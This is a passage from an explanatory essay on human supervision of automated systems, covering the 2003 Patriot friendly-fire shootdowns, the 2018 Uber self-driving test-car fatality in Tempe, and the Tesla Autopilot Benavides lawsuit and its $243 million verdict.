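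Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the two firing modes. He is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise the engagement, or the system won't fire. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. Launchers have a separate setting, standby or ready, and only a ready launcher can fire, so the no-response behaviour depends on both settings:

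| Firing mode | Launchers on standby, operator does nothing | Launchers ready, operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No shot | No shot |
| Automatic | No shot | The battery fires |

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of the interception. Hawley thinks the Army's satisfaction with the results led it to trust the mode too much. His main technical complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun.

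### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. (It was still 22 March in London, so sources give both dates.) A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their IFF signal got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched a missile that killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

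The crew had little information beyond the symbol. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of friendly aircraft. They had no Mode 1 codes loaded, possibly because of the same poor links. Their Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

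The British board did not name the firing mode in its published summary. It wrote that the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew was cut off from headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004), an aviation news outlet, changed this to "autonomous mode", which is easy to mistake for automatic fire. Scharre (2016) states explicitly in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, which needed human approval for each engagement. The board's wording is consistent with this, since the board wrote that the crew launched the missile and considered what would have happened if the crew had delayed.

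The battery that shot down the Tornado was probably in semi-automatic mode, but this rests on Scharre's account and not on a published finding of the inquiry. Some evidence suggests otherwise. The Defense Science Board called the operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic", and Hawley writes that a precaution adopted after this loss let batteries *remain* in automatic mode. These accounts could all be true if crews set the mode separately for each kind of threat. Hawley's phrase for the later incident, "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", suggests that they could.

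### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, launchers were put on standby as a precaution. Hawley believes commanders wanted a "second look" before a battery could fire. They might have expected standby to provide one because, as the table shows, a battery could not fire even in automatic mode until someone brought a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying south after bombing targets in Baghdad. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, reports that an E-3 early-warning aircraft was tracking them and had reported them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknown aircraft, and nobody had matched its tracks with the E-3's. Near Karbala, Patriot then displayed a ballistic missile heading for the area the batteries were defending.

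In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either didn't know or forgot, so the first available launcher fired. CNA similarly describes an order to switch the firing units to "operate", followed by an automatic launch a few seconds later. Neither account gives the time between the alarm and the order.

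US Central Command, which ran the war, published a different account. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command's summary said that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident as the others agreed. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. If that account is right, a person deliberately ordered the shot and the automatic mode mattered much less. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, but the public summary didn't specify which.

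The accounts also disagree about what was on the screen. CNA and Central Command describe a real jet with the wrong label. Hawley describes a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. In that account, the interceptor's seeker searched for a missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, offers an explanation that could partly reconcile them. When Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a "ghost track" that looked like a ballistic missile. If that happened here, the agreement between the two batteries was weak evidence of a missile, because the presence of two radars helped cause the false track.

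In Hawley's version, the director was a required human while the launchers were on standby, and the battery would not have fired if the director had done nothing. The order made everyone on the ground a backup, with only the missile's flight time to notice and abort. Assuming Scharre is right about the Tornado, both aircraft were lost because somebody acted on a false alarm, not because somebody failed to respond.

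### Could the crews have withheld fire?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited before firing. The British board found that if they had, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

It is harder to say why they should have waited. If the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising threats in general but not identifying false alarms. *Machine Failing* argues that even more experienced operators would have had very little time or information with which to overrule the software, which seems right for this crew.

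The objection is stronger for the F/A-18, because better information existed. CNA found that the operator hadn't examined the track data before giving the order and hadn't been following the reports that identified the jets as friendly. But a director who didn't know that "ready" meant "fire" had no reason to treat the order as the decision to shoot. An Army board of inquiry thought there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, a judgment Hawley calls hindsight bias.

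CNA would look for missed chances in earlier decisions. Planners put the batteries in the Karbala Gap without setting up corridors for aircraft returning to base, and the crews' training and doctrine didn't stress comparing their own tracks with information from elsewhere. Changing any of these decisions could have protected the jet without relying on someone to doubt a missile warning within seconds.

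### What the inquiries blamed

The British board listed contributory causes on both sides:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The rules of engagement didn't prevent a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft in self-defence.
- Firing doctrine and training encouraged crews to shoot early.
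- Poor communications and missing codes left the battery without information that could have identified the Tornado.
- The Tornado's transponder failed without the crew knowing, and their instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.
- The published return route didn't take account of where the Patriot batteries were.

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". Central Command's announcement focused more on the aircraft. In the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because a working transponder was only one of several things that would have saved the aircraft.

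The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign and judged the missile defence a substantial success, with all nine threatening ballistic missiles engaged and at least eight of those engagements successful. The board also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. A third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, caused no casualties.

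The board's most useful point for judging the crews is that the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, because coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot fire units. If, for illustration, the software made a dangerous mistake once in a million observations and made two million observations, it would mistake two friendly aircraft for missiles. With nine real missiles, 2 of 11 alarms, or 18%, would be false, even though the software was right about 99.9999% of friendly aircraft. US Patriot units actually made 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. Crews who had learned to trust the system because it rarely made mistakes needed to know how often its alarms were false.

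### Hawley on supervising an automated weapon

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air-defence branch, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley was on the Army Research Laboratory team that investigated. The losses didn't surprise him, because he had written a paper in 1992 warning about the human problems of automated air defence. An Army investigator later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

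Hawley set out the team's two main explanations in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The first was "undisciplined automation", in which designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to monitor the result and override it when it was wrong. The second was that crews misused the automation, particularly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The team avoided putting too much blame on the crews, who had done what the Army trained them to do.

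Hawley argues that monitoring is a different job from operating, and often a harder one. People can't stay alert for long when almost nothing happens. They also lose track of the situation, so when something goes wrong they need time to understand it before they can act. And they get less practice at the skills they need in an emergency. More automation can therefore require more training, but after 1991 the Army gave Patriot crews less training and assigned less experienced people to them. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the manual requires. In his experience, developers and commanders would claim "positive human control" when there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

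*Machine Failing* traces the problem further back, to how the Army bought the software. Raytheon, the main contractor, left most evaluation until development was nearly complete, when changing the basic design was too expensive. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army neither fixed this flaw nor covered it in training.

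This analysis complicates the Defense Science Board's remedy of giving operators more control, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably already had control of the shot. They lacked a reason to doubt the symbol and the means to check it. Hawley doesn't want a person to approve every shot either. He accepts that a battery facing a mass ballistic missile attack may need to run almost by itself, with a crew skilled enough to know when to intervene.

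### What the military changed

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made the batteries much less useful against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came, and Patriot didn't fire again during the campaign. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot launches in 2017.

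The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which has the same effect as standby without its drawbacks. Under Weapon Safe, operators must explicitly consent to an engagement, so they are required by design. The Army also changed the chain of command to add oversight of firing decisions. It began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the system's classifications. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The ministry said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

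Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the two losses. But Hawley wrote a year later that training was still too short, soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when the tests departed from their scripts.

### Discipline, charges and compensation

Nobody faced charges or discipline over the shootdown of the Tornado. The American Forces Press Service reported that investigators found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement.

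The record for the F/A-18 is less consistent. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". But Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a general officer's reprimand for the tactical director, for failing to abort the missile. Hawley thought the reprimand unjustified and doesn't say whether the director received it. Both accounts could be true if senior officers rejected the recommendation, but neither source confirms that they did. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was 30. His father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

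The published summaries and Hawley's accounts don't mention compensation for the three families or a penalty for Raytheon, though either may have gone unreported. Much of the evidence was hard to get or remains secret. The British inquiry took 12 months, partly because investigators had difficulty obtaining American technical data in a usable format, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified.

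## The Uber test car and its safety driver, Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber employee in the driver's seat, was streaming a television programme on her phone. Unlike the Patriot crews, who acted on a false alarm, Vasquez did nothing until it was too late. News reports such as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* called her the backup driver. The term matched how the car worked, since it kept driving whether or not she was watching. But Uber's rules required her constant attention, so she was also a required human by rule.

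### What the car did and what Uber asked of the driver

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software. The software did all the driving, at up to 45 mph, on an 11.2-mile loop that Uber had mapped in advance. The NTSB described the intended automation as Level 4.

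The operator had to watch the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The operator also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and Arizona law bans drivers from watching video.

What the car did without a response depended on the problem. If it was about to leave the mapped area, it sounded an alert, and if nobody took over, it gradually slowed down. Uber treated emergencies differently. It defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The car then went through these steps:

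1. The software held back from braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real. The operator got no alert during this second, which Uber called "action suppression".
2. If braking within the limits could still prevent the crash, the car braked.
3. If it couldn't, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It did not brake hard just to soften the impact.

In the worst emergencies, only the operator could brake hard. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. It also had Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brakes couldn't prioritize between conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, but the NTSB found that Uber's software didn't fully replace the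 Volvo system.

### The last six seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and from a camera facing the driver.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Radar detects her; the software sees no conflict |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | The software assumes she is stationary |
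| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | It again assumes she is stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | It predicts she will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | The prediction switches too |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | It assumes she is stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | It predicts she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | She is partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
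| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Steering around her is no longer possible; the one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | 43 | Bicycle | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | The alert sounds and the car plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the software |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The changing labels did so much harm because the software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. It treated Herzberg as a new object each time, so it did not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

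Most of the time in which braking could have helped had passed before the one-second delay began, though the delay has had a lot of attention. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at just over 30 mph, because the cap on how fast braking could build up left too little time to reach full force. With the looser cap that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s.

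Volvo's standard automatic braking would probably have done better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

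An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash too. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

### Why the NTSB blamed more than the driver

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, long enough for the car to travel a third of a mile at 45 mph.

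The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with the tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car.

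Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because they checked so little footage, the true number of offenders could have been much higher. The company knew that operators used phones, but it dealt with them individually and did not change the job. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award.

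The NTSB also criticised Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight. Under the governor's order of 1 March 2018, a company testing a car with nobody inside had to declare in writing that the car could reach a minimal risk condition. A company with a person in the car did not have to submit anything. The Pentagon similarly exempts some defensive weapons from senior review if a human supervises them. Both rules treat the person as a safeguard without requiring a check of how well that person can do the job.

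Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing after the crash, but as of November 2019 the state still let other companies test the way Uber had. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, published guidance asking companies to use a second operator or extra training when testing above 25 mph, but its permit scheme was voluntary.

The last contributing factor was Herzberg's own decision to cross away from a crosswalk. The NTSB thought methamphetamine had possibly impaired her judgment.

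These findings did not determine anyone's legal liability. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

### A settlement, a clearance and a guilty plea

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019). In March 2019 Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from a neighbouring county who was handling the case for Maricopa County, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further and get an expert to analyse what a person in her seat would have seen. The NTSB published its full findings about Uber's safety culture eight months later.

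Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She pleaded to an "undesignated" felony, which a court can reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completes her probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

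The plea meant no jury had to decide what Vasquez was looking at. She had told the NTSB that she was using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she wasn't. Her lawyers later said she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB had footage of her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the drive, and concluded that she was looking there. In both versions she wasn't watching the road, but the lawyers' version would have implicated Uber more, because the distraction would have come from work.

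Uber had given the safety driver two jobs, watching the road and recording events on a tablet, though the prosecutor told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only," according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. Recording events didn't cause this crash, since she hadn't touched the tablet for 19 minutes, but the colleague who used to do that job might have told her to put the phone away.

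### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, protecting the technology's reputation. She defined a moral crumple zone as a case in which people wrongly hold a human responsible who had limited control over the system.

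One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's cooling water, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another part of the system. They shut off pumps that the reactor needed, and newspapers blamed human error. Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation.

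Elish also gave a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians had no way to tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. The press therefore blamed the computer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity and an operator is close at hand.

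Within days of the Tempe crash, the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. Elish, who wrote before the NTSB's final report, thought it reasonable to question whether anyone should have had the driver's job as Uber had designed it.

Elish's concept fits the punishment well, since Vasquez was the only person convicted, but it fits Vasquez's degree of control less well. The operators at Three Mile Island had the wrong information, while Vasquez had a clear view of the road, a working brake and enough time to use it. Although she had little control over how the software classified Herzberg, she had a great deal over whether the car hit Herzberg. Elish's account would also predict that investigators treated the technology as faultless, and they did not.

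Vasquez deserved some of the blame, and she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber could probably have prevented it too, by solving the radar problem and leaving Volvo's emergency braking on, and it did solve that problem within nine months after the crash. Only Vasquez's failure led to a conviction. "Moral crumple zone" is a useful description of that imbalance, but it doesn't mean that Vasquez was innocent.

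### How well people can monitor automation

Uber's share of the blame depends partly on whether it had given Vasquez a job that people can do. The classic argument that people can't do this kind of job comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, she wrote, then ask a person to check the automation. She cited experiments from the 1940s and 1950s showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect rare faults, and that the response must also be automatic if a failure develops within seconds. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the system.

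Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to delay both the brakes and the alarm for one second.

Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators watch dials, and a road offers more to look at. Later experiments also suggest that "impossible" is too strong. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, explain that detection usually gets worse during the first 15 minutes of a monotonous task and then levels off. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (2020), a study of air traffic controllers, cites a fall of 15% over 30 minutes. A monitor who began by catching 90% of problems would then still catch about three quarters of them, which is useful but not good enough when nothing else will brake in an emergency.

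McWilliams and Ward reviewed 20 papers on drivers supervising partial automation. All but two used simulators, the samples ranged from 10 to 184 people, and no drive lasted longer than an hour. Drivers commonly responded more slowly to emergencies the longer they supervised. They were also commonly slower than people driving manually. In the largest study, participants drove a simulator for 35 minutes, and some could use automation. Engagement fell significantly more among those who did.

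The effect isn't always large. *Mind the road* (2025), a simulator study that also recorded brain activity, found no overall difference in response times between automated and manual driving, but responses slowed slightly over time under automation and stayed fairly stable in manual driving. An earlier brain-activity study, *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (2017), found that attention could drop even during short periods of automation, so fatigue is probably not the whole explanation.

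This research applies only indirectly to Vasquez. McWilliams and Ward were measuring how attention fades in people who are trying to watch, so they excluded studies in which drivers could do something else at the same time. Vasquez put her phone in place before she set off, and the streaming began at about the time she reached public roads, so her attention was divided from the start rather than fading over the 39 minutes.

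A better explanation is automation complacency, or monitoring a system too little because it seldom fails. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Boredom also makes distraction more tempting. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (2021) describes how drivers whose vigilance has dropped tend to stop monitoring and turn to other activities. These effects do not excuse streaming a programme at the wheel, but they made such behaviour predictable, and an employer with 254 operators in Tempe should have planned for it.

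### Changes to the safety driver's job

Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. This made inattention much easier to detect, but the chime didn't stop the car, so the driver was still required only by rule. A train's alerter, by contrast, eventually applies the brakes if the driver is inactive.

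After the crash, Uber also cut the time operators could drive before a compulsory break from 4.5 hours to two. The original 4.5 hours was nine times Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective visual attention, and two hours is still four times that limit.

The industry has since started to treat the job as a distinct skill. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (July 2026) set out a procedure for certifying people who test automated cars, including a skills exam. Drivers can use the certificate to prove their ability, and test facilities can ask for it when hiring. The procedure is a recommended practice, not a legal requirement. Certification may well produce better drivers, but it probably would not have saved Herzberg. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training, and the NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors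 in the crash.

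## Tesla Autopilot and the Benavides verdict

Tesla asks its customers to do roughly the job that Uber trained and paid Rafaela Vasquez to do. Its Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash, although the driver admitted he wasn't looking at the road. The jury put two thirds of the fault on him and one third on Tesla.

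### Hands required by design, attention by rule

The most detailed public account of the case is the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided what could go to trial. Autopilot in a 2019 Model S combined adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Each time a driver engaged Autosteer, a message told them to keep their hands on the wheel. The owner's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, "with a fully attentive driver".

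A sensor enforced part of this rule by measuring the small turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. If it detected none, the car displayed a warning and then chimed. A driver who ignored the chimes got a "strikeout", which turned Autopilot off. But Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the driver could turn it back on by shifting into park and then into drive. According to Tesla's manuals, if the driver never took the wheel, the car would finally switch on its hazard lights and slow to a stop.

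The design therefore required only a hand on the wheel, although Tesla's rules also required the driver to pay attention. If a driver let go of the wheel and ignored every warning, the car would eventually stop, much like a train with an alerter. A driver who kept a hand on the wheel could keep using Autopilot while looking at the floor. Some owners wedged an orange or a water bottle into the wheel to imitate a hand.

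### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo from his office in Boca Raton, about 100 miles away. His route took him along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road. Autopilot limited its cruise control to 45 mph on such roads, so McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. A message warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal, but the car continued to steer itself.

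McGee was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible alert, and its emergency brakes never engaged, although they could work at up to 90 mph. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and displayed a visual alert. At 62 mph, the car covers about 150 feet in that time, most of it before a driver can react and brake. If McGee had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view of the junction at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, before reaching it.

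McGee's foot on the accelerator complicates the question of who was driving. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when the pedal is pressed down by 20%, and that McGee never pressed it further. They disagreed about whether pressing it had disabled the automatic braking. McGee was controlling the speed while the car did at least some of the steering. If he had lifted his foot, the car would have returned to cruise control at its set speed.

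### The case against Tesla

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for product liability. Judge Bloom dismissed their claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). The claims that went to trial were defective design and failure to warn drivers properly. The plaintiffs said the design lacked stricter driver monitoring, a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

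The plaintiffs' evidence on monitoring was the strongest. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and continue with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but didn't significantly restrict his access.

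Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, suggests asking two things after a crash blamed on an inattentive driver. Did the monitoring system detect the inattention, and did the car then act to reduce the risk? McGee's car had detected his inattention many times, at least when his hands were off the wheel, but the penalty lasted only until he changed gear twice. In a later recall, Tesla introduced longer suspensions for repeated misuse. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought these would "probably" have kept McGee from using Autopilot that day.

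The argument about roads was simpler. Tesla told owners in its manual not to use Autosteer on a road like this one, but the software let them. Tesla could have used the car's location to block it, a method known as geofencing. The car already limited cruise control to 45 mph on roads other than highways, so the software could evidently tell the two apart.

The plaintiffs also relied on Tesla's marketing. In a company video, Tesla had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", which is close to saying that the human was required by rule but not by design. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that within about a year "having a human intervene will decrease safety".

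It is less clear that any of this influenced McGee. No evidence showed that he had seen the video or heard Musk's statements, and he didn't think Musk had affected his decision to buy the car. Cummings acknowledged she had no data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

McGee knew that he had to watch for stop signs, but he expected the car to brake for a parked vehicle. *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025) quotes his testimony that he "trusted the technology too much." His trust may have come more from using the car than from advertising, since months of inattention had led to nothing worse than a few stops at the roadside.

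### Tesla's defence

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) called the crash "entirely the doing" of a reckless driver. It argued that McGee had ignored its warnings and overridden its safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. Tesla said tests of that year's most advanced cars confirmed this. It also said that penalising the company would discourage manufacturers from introducing features that save lives.

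This is a good answer to the claim about braking. A car that brakes while its driver is pressing the accelerator can cause crashes, and one that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily. The defence is even stronger when the driver presses the accelerator harder. In a later Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

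It is a weaker answer to the other two claims. Tesla stressed that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified a comparable 2019 car with all the features they wanted, but General Motors had been selling Cadillacs with two of them since 2017. Its Super Cruise system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking.

Causation was the hardest point for the plaintiffs to prove. Drivers drop phones in ordinary cars too, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Cummings conceded that she couldn't know whether McGee would have put his phone down if Autopilot had been unavailable. But the plaintiffs only had to show that the defects were a substantial factor in the injuries, and Judge Bloom thought a jury could find that they were. She wrote that McGee's admission of careless driving didn't automatically make him solely responsible, because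 he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

### How a third of the fault became $243 million

On 1 August 2025, the jury valued the harm at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that $59 million of this was for the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents. The remaining $70 million was for Angulo.

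| $ million | Benavides Leon | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | 59.00 | 70.00 | 129.00 |
| McGee's 67% | 39.53 | 46.90 | 86.43 |
| Tesla's 33% | 19.47 | 23.10 | 42.57 |
| Punitive damages, Tesla only | | | 200.00 |
| Tesla's total | | | 242.57 |

Tesla owed about half as much in compensatory damages as McGee's nominal share of $86.43 million, but punitive damages raised Tesla's total to 2.8 times that share. Compensatory damages pay for harm, so a court can divide them according to who caused it. The jury imposed punitive damages, which punish bad conduct, on Tesla alone.

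McGee didn't have to pay that amount either. He had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum, so he wasn't a defendant. Before the trial, Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of what the jury awarded.

The result also depended on who was suing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most US states, a driver who is 67% at fault can't recover anything from the other party. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's fault reduced what Tesla owed them but didn't eliminate it.

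### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

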